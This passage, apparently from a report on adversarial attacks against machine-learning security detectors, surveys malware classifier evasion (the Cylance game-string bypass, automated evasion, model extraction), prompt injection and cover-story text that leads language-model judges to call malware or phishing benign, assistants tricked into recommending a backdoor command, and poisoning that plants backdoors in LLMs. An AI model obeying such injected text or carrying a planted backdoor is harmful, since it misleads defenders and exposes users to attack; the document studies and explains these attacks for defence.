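A, B and C are the matrices, and g is a function such as tanh that keeps values within a fixed range. The formula describes a small neural network, though Skylight Cyber, whose researchers say they are not machine-learning experts, took it for an approximation of one. Matrices of these sizes hold about 1.86 million numbers, far too many to understand by reading them.

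The researchers found the model's weakness through an exception list. After scoring a file, the product compared it with a few dozen stored profiles, and if the file was close enough to one, the profile's verdict replaced the model's. The researchers guessed that Cylance had added these profiles to correct mistakes. Disguising malware as one of the exempted programs seemed hopeless because it meant matching thousands of features. But one profile was named after an online game. The researchers reasoned that if Cylance had retrained the model after adding that exception, the model might have learned to treat anything resembling the game as harmless.

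Many of the features also depended on text. The product computed a hash of every string in a file (a short fingerprint that can't easily be reversed) and looked it up in a table. The table held only hashes, so the researchers couldn't see which strings would help. Instead, they bought the game, extracted about 5 megabytes of text from its main program, and appended all of it to Mimikatz. Windows ignores data in that position, so Mimikatz ran as before, but its score rose from −852 to +999.

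They cut the addition to 60 kilobytes by keeping only the strings whose hashes appeared in the model's table. In September they identified the game as Rocket League and said other games worked too.

#### How often it worked

Published success rates run from 50% to 100%, mostly because the tests differed. Skylight Cyber first tested the ten most common malware programs of May 2019. It reported 100% success for these in its summary, but in the body of the post it wrote only that "almost all" of them went from very bad scores to good ones. Ten files are too few for the difference to matter much.

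Skylight's larger test used 384 malicious files from online collections. Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) says that about 84% of them got through once the researchers had added the strings, and that the average score rose from −0.92 to 0.63 on the −1 to 1 scale. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* says "over 83%". Both figures fit about 322 files. When the researchers appended the same strings several times, the share rose to 88.54%, or 340 files, which is presumably the "almost 90 percent" in SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution*.

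The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the remaining two figures. It puts the reported rate at approximately 85%, which looks like a rounding of Skylight's result, and adds that Cylance measured 50% in internal tests. Nobody can tell which rate is closer to what a customer would have seen without knowing which files Cylance used. The CERT Coordination Center didn't think the difference mattered, because an unskilled attacker could easily find a working bypass at either rate.

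#### Cylance's reply and the fix

Skylight did not warn Cylance before going to the press. In its first statement, quoted by SC Media, Cylance acknowledged that someone could use the issue to bypass the product's anti-malware component. Three days later, BlackBerry, Cylance's owner, said the issue was "not a universal bypass as reported" but a way to bypass one of several anti-malware components in certain circumstances.

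The method failed on at least one file in ten, so calling it "universal" was too strong. The second half of the reply is less convincing. According to Vice, the researchers also ran modified malware on virtual machines with the product installed, and no other part of the product stopped it. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, told Vice that the product did have signatures and hand-written heuristics, but that the AI took precedence. The previous section described this arrangement, in which a "benign" verdict overrides the rules.

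BlackBerry added controls to the parser that were meant to detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score. It also added a way for the model to detect when some features carry a disproportionate share of the weight, and it removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

The last of these can cause false alarms. In the invented scanner, a harmless program that is packed, makes two suspicious calls and contains four familiar strings has a z of 1 and passes. Without the strings feature, its z is 3 and its score is 0.953, so the scanner blocks it unless retraining changes the other weights. Adi Ashkenazy, Skylight's chief executive, similarly told Vice that the bias towards games was there because Cylance had been getting false alarms on them. Permeh expected retraining to be quick.

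BlackBerry fixed its cloud scoring first, then began sending a patch automatically to customers' machines on 21 July. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to block Skylight's particular strings and make similar tricks harder to find, but thought attackers could "almost certainly" still find some using the remaining features. In September, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told the researchers that the enterprise edition was fixed, but they couldn't verify this.

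Skylight believed that the same process would work on other "pure AI" products. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* objected that it was unclear which products that phrase covers. The researchers hadn't tested any others, and the bias they found came from Cylance's exception list. Their method of running the vendor's scoring code in private and looking for a feature that is easy to add could more plausibly carry over to other products.

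### Automated evasion, 2017 to 2021

Two years earlier, Anderson and colleagues had tried to automate the search with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards which ones work. Their program could make up to 20 changes to each malicious file, choosing from about ten kinds that included adding unused imports, renaming sections, appending bytes and packing. It earned a reward when the file got past the detector, a set of decision trees trained on 100,000 files. The program had up to 100,000 practice rounds against this detector.

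On 200 new files, the 2017 tool succeeded 16% of the time when given only verdicts and 14% when given scores. Random changes succeeded 13% of the time, and the six-file difference between that and the tool's better result is well within chance. *MAB-Malware* (2020) later compared several such tools and found that this one worked almost as well with its learning switched off. A better-designed learner produced variants that evaded MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, for 97.72% of 5,000 samples, and the 2018 EMBER model, a predecessor of EMBER2024, for 74.4%. The low success rates in 2017 were therefore due more to a weak attack than to a strong detector.

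For the 2019 competition, Endgame and two partners gave contestants 50 malicious files and full knowledge of three models, including their parameters. The models were MalConv, a version of MalConv limited to looking for signs of malice, and the 2018 EMBER model. According to the second-placed team, from the Brazilian university UFPR, the main rule was that each modified file had to leave the same traces in a sandbox as the original. Each file was worth one point per model, for a maximum of 150.

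About 70 people registered and 11 got past at least one model, according to MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*, written by one of the organisers. William Fleshman reached 150 points on 28 August, less than three weeks after the start, and another contestant followed within hours. The models were easy targets in that they had no lists of known files or other layers behind them, but they were also unusually strict. Endgame had set their thresholds so that every model flagged all 50 files, which made the two neural networks flag more than half of all harmless files too. A vendor couldn't sell a product with so many false alarms, yet contestants still got all 50 files past the models.

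They did so simply, by appending data, adding sections copied from harmless programs, or using a packer. MRG Effitas found that ordinary antivirus signatures still caught most of the files with appended data, because the malicious code was still there to match. Added sections fooled more scanners, including some commercial machine-learning ones. Packing worked on some files, though many models treat any packed file as suspicious. Some even flagged the Windows calculator after the organisers packed it.

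By the 2021 edition, defenders could do much better. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports almost 90,000 submissions designed to evade the malware models, of which the best models missed fewer than 0.2%. Even at that rate, up to 180 submissions could have succeeded, and one success is enough for an attacker who can easily try again.

The same competition had a track for phishing pages, and CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* reports that four teams earned full marks against all seven models. The quickest needed 320 queries, while the organisers' testers, who knew something of the system's internals, had needed about 5,000. The third-placed contestant found a harmless page that all seven models accepted and added his phishing page to it piece by piece. Web pages suit this kind of attack because scripts can assemble what the victim sees after the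 page loads.

### Detectors in 2026

More recent measurements show a wide gap between old and current detectors. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) ran five automated evasion tools on tens of thousands of real malware files and kept the best result for each. The 2018 EMBER model then missed 98.35% of the files it had originally detected in one collection and 92.20% in the other.

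Those numbers are striking, but the model, which researchers still use as a standard target, was a poor detector of these files to begin with. It caught only 42.1% of the unmodified malware in the first collection, while the EMBER2024 model caught 97.6%. When Košťál and Jureček aimed their tools at EMBER2024, relatively few attempts succeeded. They conclude that none of the tools could evade advanced classifiers within reasonable limits of time and file size.

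Among commercial antivirus products, most of the ten leading engines resisted the modified files well, but some of the other engines on VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with about 70 products, missed many of them. Tools trained against the 2018 model did worst against the leading products. Košťál and Jureček didn't check that the modified files still ran, so the evasion rates are upper limits on the share of files an attacker could have used. The engines on VirusTotal may also lack protections that customers get, such as cloud analysis, so the same products may do better on a customer's machine.

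MalwareTotal's developers claimed different results for their tool, with evasion rates of 92.63% and 98.52% against two commercial products, according to Košťál and Jureček. Košťál and Jureček had to replace the tool's commercial packer with a free one and retrain the tool, which may account for some of the difference. If so, that would suggest that much of the tool's reported success depended on the commercial packer.

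Real products have several layers, and Ponte and colleagues built a layered system to see how an attacker's knowledge affects the system as a whole. It first checks a file against signatures. A static model then estimates, without running the file, the probability p that it is malicious. The system releases the file if p ≤ δ and blocks it if p ≥ 1 − δ. Otherwise, it sends the file to a slower model that judges the program's behaviour in an emulator. The researchers tried values of δ from 0.0001 to about 0.037.

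They imagined four attackers. One knows nothing and practises on a public model. Another has the signatures, which products often store on the customer's machine. A third has stolen the static model but doesn't know about the signatures, and the last has both. The better-informed attackers evaded the system more effectively. A larger δ saves time because fewer files need the slow analysis, but it also gives the attacker a wider range of scores that keep a file from reaching the emulator. The invented scanner's review range had the same weakness.

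The attackers in this experiment only added content to files. Ponte and colleagues found no stable tools for attacking the behavioural model, so how well it would resist attacks designed against it is still unknown.

### Practising on a copy

The third of those attackers needs a copy of the model, which has become much easier to get. *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis* (Chester, 2026) describes work at SpecterOps, a company that tests its clients' defences. Chester gave a language model (first OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, then GPT-5.5-Cyber) a reverse-engineering tool and a copy of Cortex XDR, Palo Alto Networks' endpoint product. A short script restarted the model whenever it stopped, with access to its earlier notes.

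It recovered seven machine-learning models and thousands of detection rules, and wrote programs that ran the models on files Chester chose. The model for Windows programs is a set of decision trees, like the EMBER2024 model. It uses 22,977 features and a threshold of 0.88. An attacker with this model is in the position that Skylight's researchers reached by hand in 2019, but also knows the threshold. Chester says his company has done the same to every major vendor's product.

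Chester confirmed some of the extracted rules by deliberately triggering them, and he used one of the product's own exceptions to perform an action it normally blocks. He gives no evasion rate for the models, so the evidence that the models were copied correctly is better than the evidence that the copies make evasion easy. He also points out that these products send data to the vendor's servers for further analysis, which a copy of the local models doesn't reproduce.

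Phone apps with built-in models, like the ten Android apps mentioned earlier, have the same exposure.

An attacker who can't obtain the model may be able to build a substitute from its outputs. The standard example is a 2019 case involving Proofpoint's email filter (CVE-2019-20634). The filter wrote its scores into email headers, where recipients could read them. Researchers collected the scores, trained their own model to reproduce them, and used this copy to work out how to write emails that the real filter would score favourably.

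If a model is simple enough, its scores can even reveal its parameters. Suppose an attacker knows which three features the invented scanner measures, but not their weights. The attacker can compute z from a score s, because z = ln(s / (1 − s)). The attacker submits the original malicious file and three variants.

| File | Score | z | What the attacker learns | Verdict alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
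| Original | 0.982 | 4 | Starting point | Blocked |
| One more familiar string | 0.971 | 3.5 | Strings have weight −0.5 | Blocked |
| One more suspicious call | 0.993 | 5 | Calls have weight 1 | Blocked |
| Unpacked | 0.881 | 2 | Packing has weight 2 | Released |

The constant is 4 − 2 − 3 = −1, so the attacker has recovered the entire model, up to rounding, from four queries. An attacker who saw only the verdicts would learn from the same queries only that unpacking helps. Four subtractions won't recover a network with 1.86 million weights, but an approximate copy can be good enough, as the Proofpoint case showed.

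In the 2017 experiment, however, the program that received scores did no better than the one that received verdicts. Anderson and colleagues suspected that the program given scores pursued small improvements and missed larger ones. An attacker can therefore fail to make good use of scores, but that is no reason for a vendor to reveal them. Hiding scores protects a model on the vendor's servers better than one on the customer's machine, where an attacker can call the scoring code directly.

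### Stickers on a road

Outside security products, the attacker often can't alter the input directly. In March 2019, researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab made a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes by putting stickers on the surface of a closed test course. The CERT Coordination Center cites this as one of its three examples of the effects of misclassification, and mentions later demonstrations with projected images, some of them projected from drones.

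An attacker using stickers doesn't have to keep a program working, which is the malware author's main difficulty. However, the attacker controls only part of what the camera sees. The rest depends on the light and the car's position, and the stickers have to work while the car is moving. The attacker also has to visit the roadside, so one attack doesn't affect every car the way one set of strings worked on most of Skylight's files. But a driver has only seconds to notice and correct the error, and the closed-course demonstration doesn't show how often drivers would do so.

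### What real attackers do

Much of this research assumes an adversary who studies the model. A common objection is that criminals rarely bother, because easier tricks work. Endgame made this point when it announced its own competition, saying that attackers more often change their source code or compiler settings. MRG Effitas ranks packers as the leading way to get past static antivirus signatures. Ponte and colleagues describe packing and obfuscation as widely used in practice, though they leave both out of their experiments. These are expert judgements rather than counts, which would be hard to get because a successful evasion looks to the defender like a harmless file.

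The experiments also suggest that attackers can evade a classifier without learned or gradient-based methods. In 2017, random changes did about as well as learned ones, and Skylight's researchers did not calculate any gradients. Košťál and Jureček cite a later tool, AMG, whose random version evaded commercial antivirus products 11.65% of the time, compared with 2.31% for the version trained against the EMBER model. They also report that packing with UPX, a free program, was the most consistently effective change in the original reinforcement-learning tests.

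So the objection is probably right about methods, but it's a poor reason to worry less about evasion, since it amounts to saying that attackers don't need the difficult methods. The experiments may even understate the danger, because researchers edit finished programs and can mostly only add to them, whereas the malware's author has the source code and can also remove code, restructure the program and recompile it.

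It helps defenders that simple tricks tend to fool one kind of check at a time. Appended text fooled Cylance's model, yet conventional signatures caught most of the padded files in the 2019 competition. An attacker needs to understand both checks to get past them, and until recently that took weeks of skilled work on each product. Chester describes a language model doing much of that work unattended, on the signatures as well as the models. If criminals can do the same, they may start tailoring files to particular products more often than the older evidence suggests.

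## Language models that judge text written by attackers

The game text that fooled Cylance's model worked regardless of its meaning. Language models respond to what text means, so when a product uses one to reach a verdict, an attacker can add a sentence that offers an innocent explanation for the evidence or tells the model what to answer. Products already use language models to assess reported emails, describe suspicious programs and sort security alerts.

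### Instructions and evidence in one sequence

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each possible next token is. To turn one into a judge, a developer writes instructions, for example to decide whether an email is phishing and to reply in a fixed format. The product adds the email to the instructions, the model continues the combined text, and ordinary code reads the verdict from the continuation. A product that blocks malicious emails therefore acts when

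f(θ, s + x) = "malicious"

where s is the developer's instructions, x is the suspect email, and + joins them into one sequence.

In the file scanner's formula, f(θ, φ(x)) ≥ τ, the feature extractor φ gave the model only a fixed list of measurements from the attacker's file. Suppose a malicious file contains a sentence claiming that the vendor has approved it. The invented scanner would at most count the sentence as one familiar string, lowering z by 0.5, and packing and suspicious calls would count as much as before. A language model's parameters also stay fixed, but its response to each part of the text depends on the other parts. Without this dependence, it couldn't follow a developer's instructions, but the same dependence lets one sentence in an email change how the model interprets the rest.

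Chat models have reserved tokens that mark where the developer's instructions end and other material begins. A template stored with the model inserts these tokens, and an attacker who can edit the template can add instructions there too. Developers also train models to give the developer's instructions priority. But the markers are part of the same token sequence as the text they separate, and the priority is a tendency learned in training that no separate code enforces.

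Attackers often need no special way to deliver their text. Pandey and Bhujang point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) that a server's logs record the web addresses visitors request, the browser names they report and the usernames they try. Someone probing the server chooses all of these, so a single request can carry both the attack and a message to the model that later reads the log. On a phishing site, the attacker writes the whole page. Koide, Nakano and Chiba describe in *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) how text in HTML comments or nearly invisible lettering reaches the model without alerting the victim.

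### What attackers have tried

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands uploaded a half-finished piece of malware to VirusTotal. It included text telling any model that read the code to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and report that it had found no malware. According to Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), this failed against OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, which continued the analysis. Check Point's *AI Evasion* adds that the company's analysis system flagged the file and noted the attempted injection. Check Point, which sells security products, calls this the first documented case of its kind. Its researchers could only guess whether the malware's author meant the attempt seriously.

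StrongestLayer, which sells email protection, reported a more complete attack called "Chameleon's Trap". An email sent on 6 September 2025 posed as an invoice from Booking.com. According to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*, hidden text instructed a language model to classify the email as benign and supplied a ready-made low-risk assessment. The attachment exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2022, and a file it downloaded contained another injection. The article describes the injections as a way to bypass AI scanners but doesn't identify any scanner they fooled.

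By 2026, attackers were hiding text more often, though most of it contained no commands. In May, Bertiger and Wescott of the email-security company Sublime Security described one scam email that hid an Adidas newsletter and another that hid a passage from a romance novel. They say that fewer than 1% of the injections they see use the familiar command to ignore previous instructions. Sublime's product caught both emails. Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen cases in one week, but said of the tactic, "We did not see it work".

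A month later, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injections Sublime sees in the wild try to obtain a benign verdict. They also described a phishing campaign with a more elaborate payload. Its hidden text imitated the data a browser assistant receives about open tabs, and was written as if the assistant were describing its own task. Sublime's product also caught this campaign.

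Sublime Security's "almost all" depends partly on its definition of indirect prompt injection, which covers hidden text meant to push a malicious verdict towards benign, including newsletters and novels. If the term covers only text that a model follows as an instruction, emails padded with newsletters or novels have more in common with Skylight's game strings. Hidden text may also not be aimed at a language model. Microsoft (2026) found a large phishing campaign that used invisible characters, a trick known from prompt-injection research, only to split words like "funding" so that email filters wouldn't recognise them.

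All three companies sell defences against the attacks they describe, and none shows a successful injection. The absence of successful cases isn't strong evidence that such attacks fail, because a vendor can describe only the attacks it notices. Experiments are more informative because the researchers know which inputs are malicious.

### A cover story for malware

In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested text that explains the evidence without giving orders. They extracted imported functions, text strings and other details from 50 malicious Windows programs without running them. A language model then used these details to classify each program as benign, unknown, suspicious or malicious. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 35 of the unmodified programs as malicious, and the main tests used those 35.

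The researchers then added text that the programs never execute. It presents the malware as part of a real security product and gives innocent reasons for what it does. Security software does watch other programs and capture screens, so the story explains the suspicious functions without hiding them. Gemini now called 30 of the 35 programs benign. When the researchers instead put direct commands to the model in the same place in the file, Gemini called none of the programs benign.

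The story works better when it fits the program. Among earlier versions, merely describing the file as an academic sample changed 40% of Gemini's verdicts to benign, claiming authorised security testing changed 51%, and using the security-product story without its supporting details changed 83%. In a second test, with a Linux version of the story, Gemini called 16 of 40 Linux malware programs benign. Much of the malware in that test resembled code for hijacking internet-connected devices, which a security product is less likely to contain.

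OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, both newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, called none of the 35 Windows programs benign. But GPT-5.5 Pro gave 25 of them a verdict less severe than malicious, and Claude did so for 15. The attack may not account for all of these verdicts, because Choi and colleagues chose the programs by Gemini's original verdicts, and the other models might have called some of them suspicious even without the attack. Where Claude still called a program malicious, its reasons included that legitimate products rarely contain text excusing their own behaviour.

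Telling Gemini to treat strings and metadata as attacker-controlled and to verify them helped, but it still classified 15 of the 35 programs as benign, compared with 29 in a parallel run without those instructions. Choi and colleagues left the programs' code unchanged, so they inferred that the malware would still work, but they didn't run the modified files to check.

### Logs and phishing pages

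Pandey and Bhujang ran a similar comparison on security logs, using OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini. Each condition had 200 invented log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks. Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model classify an attack as benign, but a note that claimed to come from a security administrator did so 68% of the time.

They then tried some simple defences. Labelling each field as untrusted data cut that 68% to 15%. Adding a filter for suspicious phrases gave 22%, and labelling the fields while limiting the model to a few fixed answers gave 33%. Fixed answers stop an attacker from dictating free text, but the model still reads the forged note before choosing an answer.

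Summaries were easier to corrupt. Text that imitated the end of the log, followed by a false conclusion, succeeded in 96% of cases with no defence and 38% with fixed answers. In the undefended summaries, the model left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. It never explicitly labelled the attack benign, so software that looks only for a "benign" label would have missed nearly every success.

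The experiment tested one older model and used no real logs, so its percentages may not apply to current products. It does show that assumptions about these attacks go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from earlier published findings, and it predicted that direct orders would work 92% of the time.

Koide and colleagues tested four models on 2,000 imitation login pages, made by combining ten brands, 25 injected messages and eight places to put them. Without the injections, the models identified every page as phishing. The researchers compared a plain prompt, a detailed prompt with instructions for checking the page, and their own defence, InjectDefuser, which marks page content as untrusted, looks up the brand's real web addresses and checks the format of the answer. They also added injections to 25 real phishing sites.

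| Model | Plain prompt | Detailed prompt | InjectDefuser | Real sites, plain prompt | Real sites, InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 52.0% | 8.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% | 70.2% | 25.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% | 77.8% | 48.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% | 67.1% | 20.4% |

These attack success rates count refusals and unreadable answers as successes, along with wrong verdicts. Whether a refusal helps an attacker depends on the product. One that blocks any page it can't assess would still stop the attack. The most effective messages again told a story, claiming that the page was for education, research or security training. With the plain prompt, such claims worked 97.3% of the time on Grok 4 Fast and 58.3% on GPT-5.

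The InjectDefuser defence also raised Gemma's false-positive rate on 250 legitimate websites to 25.2%, from 6.5% with the plain prompt. It protected GPT-5, the stronger model, without such an increase, and GPT-5's rate fell slightly from 1.6% to 1.2%.

### Graders and other judges

The same weakness appears where language models grade work or classify goods. In *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025), injected text moved reviews of scientific papers by several models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, towards acceptance. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports that injections in product documents succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials. Success rates included 59% for customs classification and 64% for chemical hazard classification. These figures count attacks that broke the output format or extracted information, as well as those that falsified content.

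An attacker may be able to develop an attack on one model and use it against another. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) found that between 50.5% and 62.6% of attacks on language-model judges carried over from one openly available model to another. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a benchmark of 15 attacks on 12 models, which found that changing only the template for the judge's instructions could shift robustness by up to 40 percentage points. An attack's success rate with one prompt is therefore a poor estimate for a product that uses another, even if both use the same model.

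### Defences that an attacker can study

Some products use a second language model to check text for injections before the first model reads it. One method gives this detector the suspect text and an instruction to repeat a secret word. If the detector follows an injection in the text instead, the secret word should be missing from its answer, and the product can reject the text.

*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) tested a strengthened version of this detector against DataFlip, an attack designed to make the detector produce the secret word anyway. When the injected task was to detect hate speech, the detector caught 1.5% of the attacks on average. Its best result was 53.5%, on the summarisation task its developers had used in training. The detector reads the attacker's text as part of its own input, so it has the same weakness as the model it protects.

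Developers have made language models considerably more resistant to attack. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In May, Anthropic tested a browser agent running Opus 4.8, and 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5, released in July, in 129 browser scenarios.

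Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results from a broader benchmark. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5 and in 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 3.1% chance, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time. The observed 20.0% is lower, which suggests that repeated attempts keep failing in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others. In OpenAI's own tests, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, attacks hidden in material that Sol read succeeded 3.77% of the time, compared with about 0.05% for direct attacks.

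Even the good results don't show how reliable a judge will be. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures in the company's alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings. The same is true of an injection test in which no attack succeeded. Injection tests also mostly count cases in which a model carries out an attacker's instruction, but the malware in Choi's experiment gave no instruction. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 assessed the evidence, as the developer had asked, and some of it was false.

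### When the judge can act

The damage depends on what the product does with each verdict. A product that closes an alert only when the verdict is "benign" would have closed the alerts for 30 of the 35 Windows programs with Gemini and for none with GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude. A product that blocks only programs rated "malicious" would have let through 31 with Gemini, 25 with GPT-5.5 Pro and 15 with Claude. If people review the suspicious programs, the attack delays the response, because analysts usually start with the most serious verdicts.

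If an injection succeeded against Microsoft's phishing agent, which closes alerts on its own, no person would review the email. When an assistant only recommends actions, a person still decides, but the recommendation can be wrong. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, up to 39% of injections led the model to recommend no action on a real attack. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) propose an alert-sorting system that requires stronger evidence for dismissing an alert. They tested it on 1,247 alerts from a simulated four-day attack. Requiring more evidence should make it harder for an attacker to get a real alert dismissed, unless the attacker also wrote the evidence.

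An assistant that can run commands can help carry out an attack as well as miss one. For *Bypassing AI Malware Analysis with Prompt Injection* (2025), Melo wrote a calculator program with a hidden function that gave an attacker remote control of the computer. Google's Gemini CLI, a coding assistant, detected the function at first but missed it after Melo added a prompt injection. In another demonstration, a user asked the assistant to explain the project, and the assistant told the user to approve a command that would have opened the remote connection. Melo, writing for the security company Pangea, doesn't report the number of trials, so the demonstrations show that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

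*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested 18 models that had tools for running commands, and 17 of them installed malware in response to a malicious prompt. In that test, the attacker prompted the model directly. A model that judges text would receive the prompt inside a file or email, where newer models have better protection, but a successful attack would still give the attacker access to the machine doing the inspection.

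### One signal among several

Vendors reasonably reply to these experiments that a purpose-built detector doesn't rely on a language model alone. StrongestLayer's Muhammad Rizwan told SC Media that security tools often have additional training on threat data and clean their inputs more thoroughly than a general chatbot, though he accepted that the underlying technology is susceptible to the same attacks. Wescott likewise advises companies to treat language-model detection as one layer of defence. Melo limits his claim to assistants that lack signature checks and behavioural analysis.

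Sublime's phishing example supports this. The product detected that the sender had never written to the company before, that the main link redirected from a Google address to a malicious one, and that the email contained an unrelated conversation. The hidden text couldn't change any of these facts. The product also flagged the text's imitation of browser data as a sign of an attack, so a failed injection can leave the attacker worse off than no injection.

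However, the same change can also weaken the other signals. Windows Defender originally detected 39 of Choi's 50 programs, but it missed 10 of those after the researchers added the cover story. Defender doesn't interpret the story, so Choi and colleagues attribute the missed detections to changes in the file's structure. If the 11 programs it had missed before stayed undetected, 21 of the 50 got past Defender. Gemini called at least 30 of the 50 benign, so between 1 and 21 programs would have got past both.

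Defender still caught 29, a good result for a product in which either check can block a file. If Gemini's verdict took precedence, as the AI verdict did in Cylance's product, at least 30 of the 50 would pass.

Narrowing the model's task doesn't remove the problem either. Koide and colleagues tested two subtasks that earlier phishing detectors give to a language model: deciding whether a page asks for login details, and naming the brand it imitates. On 40 pages with injections, attacks on the first task succeeded 25% of the time against Llama 4 and 20% against GPT-5. On the second task, the highest success rate was 12.5%, against GPT-5. The sample is small. Later stages of such a detector would receive these wrong answers as facts about the page.

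Vendors and consultants recommend adding human review more often than any other signal. Reviewers don't normally see the hidden text, but the injection can still influence them indirectly if the product shows them the model's verdict first. In Bono's trial, a wrong "not malicious" verdict made analysts much more likely to miss the email.

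## Altering a model so that it decides for the attacker

Prompt injection leaves the model unchanged. An attacker can also alter the model itself by tampering with its training data, its stored parameters, its computational graph (the stored description of its operations and their order) or the file that delivers it to the product.

The attacker usually wants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular input pattern, the trigger, switches on. If f is the honest model, f′ the altered one, δ the trigger and t the output the attacker wants, a perfect backdoor satisfies

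f′(x) = f(x) for ordinary inputs, and f′(x + δ) = t

Researchers evaluate an attack with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the altered model gets right, and it is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy before the attack. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the output the attacker chose.

### Poisoned training data

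Research on backdoors in neural networks largely starts with *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The paper describes a hypothetical company that sends its training data and network design to an outside trainer, who returns the parameters. The company tests the network on images the trainer has never seen and rejects it if the accuracy is too low. Because the company has fixed the design, the trainer can't add a separate trigger detector, so the same parameters have to process ordinary images accurately and recognise the trigger.

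The trainer copies some of the training images, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them a false label and trains the network on the originals and copies together. Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger, for all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give triggered images the false label at most 0.09% of the time.

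They then poisoned a network that finds US road signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. Each trigger was a picture about the size of a sticky note at the bottom of the sign.

| Trigger | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs labelled as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
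| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Average accuracy hardly changes, so the altered networks would pass the company's test. But accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 3.6 to 12 points, and a company that checked each type of sign separately might have noticed. The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence.

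A backdoor can partly survive retraining. Gu and colleagues took a poisoned network trained on US traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as a user might after downloading it. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on clean images and 61.6% accurate on triggered ones, while a network without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. When the researchers amplified the neurons that respond to the trigger by a factor of 20 before retraining, the poisoned network's accuracy fell to 68.3% on clean images and 45.1% on triggered ones. After retraining, the trigger only caused mistakes and no longer selected a particular label.

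This attacker controlled the whole training process, but poisoning can need much less access. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists it among the attacks that require no break-in or special privileges. For example, if a spam filter learns from the messages its users mark as spam, an attacker can send junk mail full of words from ordinary business letters. When users mark it, the filter starts to treat those words as signs of spam and blocks real letters. Gu and colleagues cite research from before deep learning in which attackers made filters block legitimate messages by influencing the training data. The damage is easier to notice than a backdoor because it affects ordinary mail.

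Language models learn from public web pages, which anyone can write. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

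The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It didn't work with 100. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 means the text has noticeably degraded, and the successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text of the 13-billion-parameter model.

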